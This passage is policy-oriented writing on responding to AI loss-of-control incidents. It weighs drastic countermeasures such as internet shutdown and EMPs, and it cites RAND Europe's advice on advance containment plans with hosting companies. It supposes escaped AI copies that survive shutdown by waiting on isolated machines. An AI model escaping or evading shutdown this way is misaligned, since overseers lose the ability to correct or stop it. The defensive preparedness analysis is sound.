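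A program that spreads by itself through other people's computers to fight a rogue AI could also get out of control. Shutting down the internet would require tens of thousands of separately run networks to disconnect, because there is no central switch, and would also halt payments and hospital systems. A copy on an isolated machine could wait until the connection returned. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse meant to disable computers would do enormous damage to power grids and the people who depend on them, might look like the start of a war, and could leave well-shielded data centers with their own generators running.

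The legal and practical obstacles to cutting an AI system's power show that less drastic measures need preparation too. RAND Europe's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and developers agree in advance on how to detect, escalate and contain such incidents. For escaped copies, that would mean having a current list of contacts at each large hosting company and a legal basis for asking them to act within minutes.
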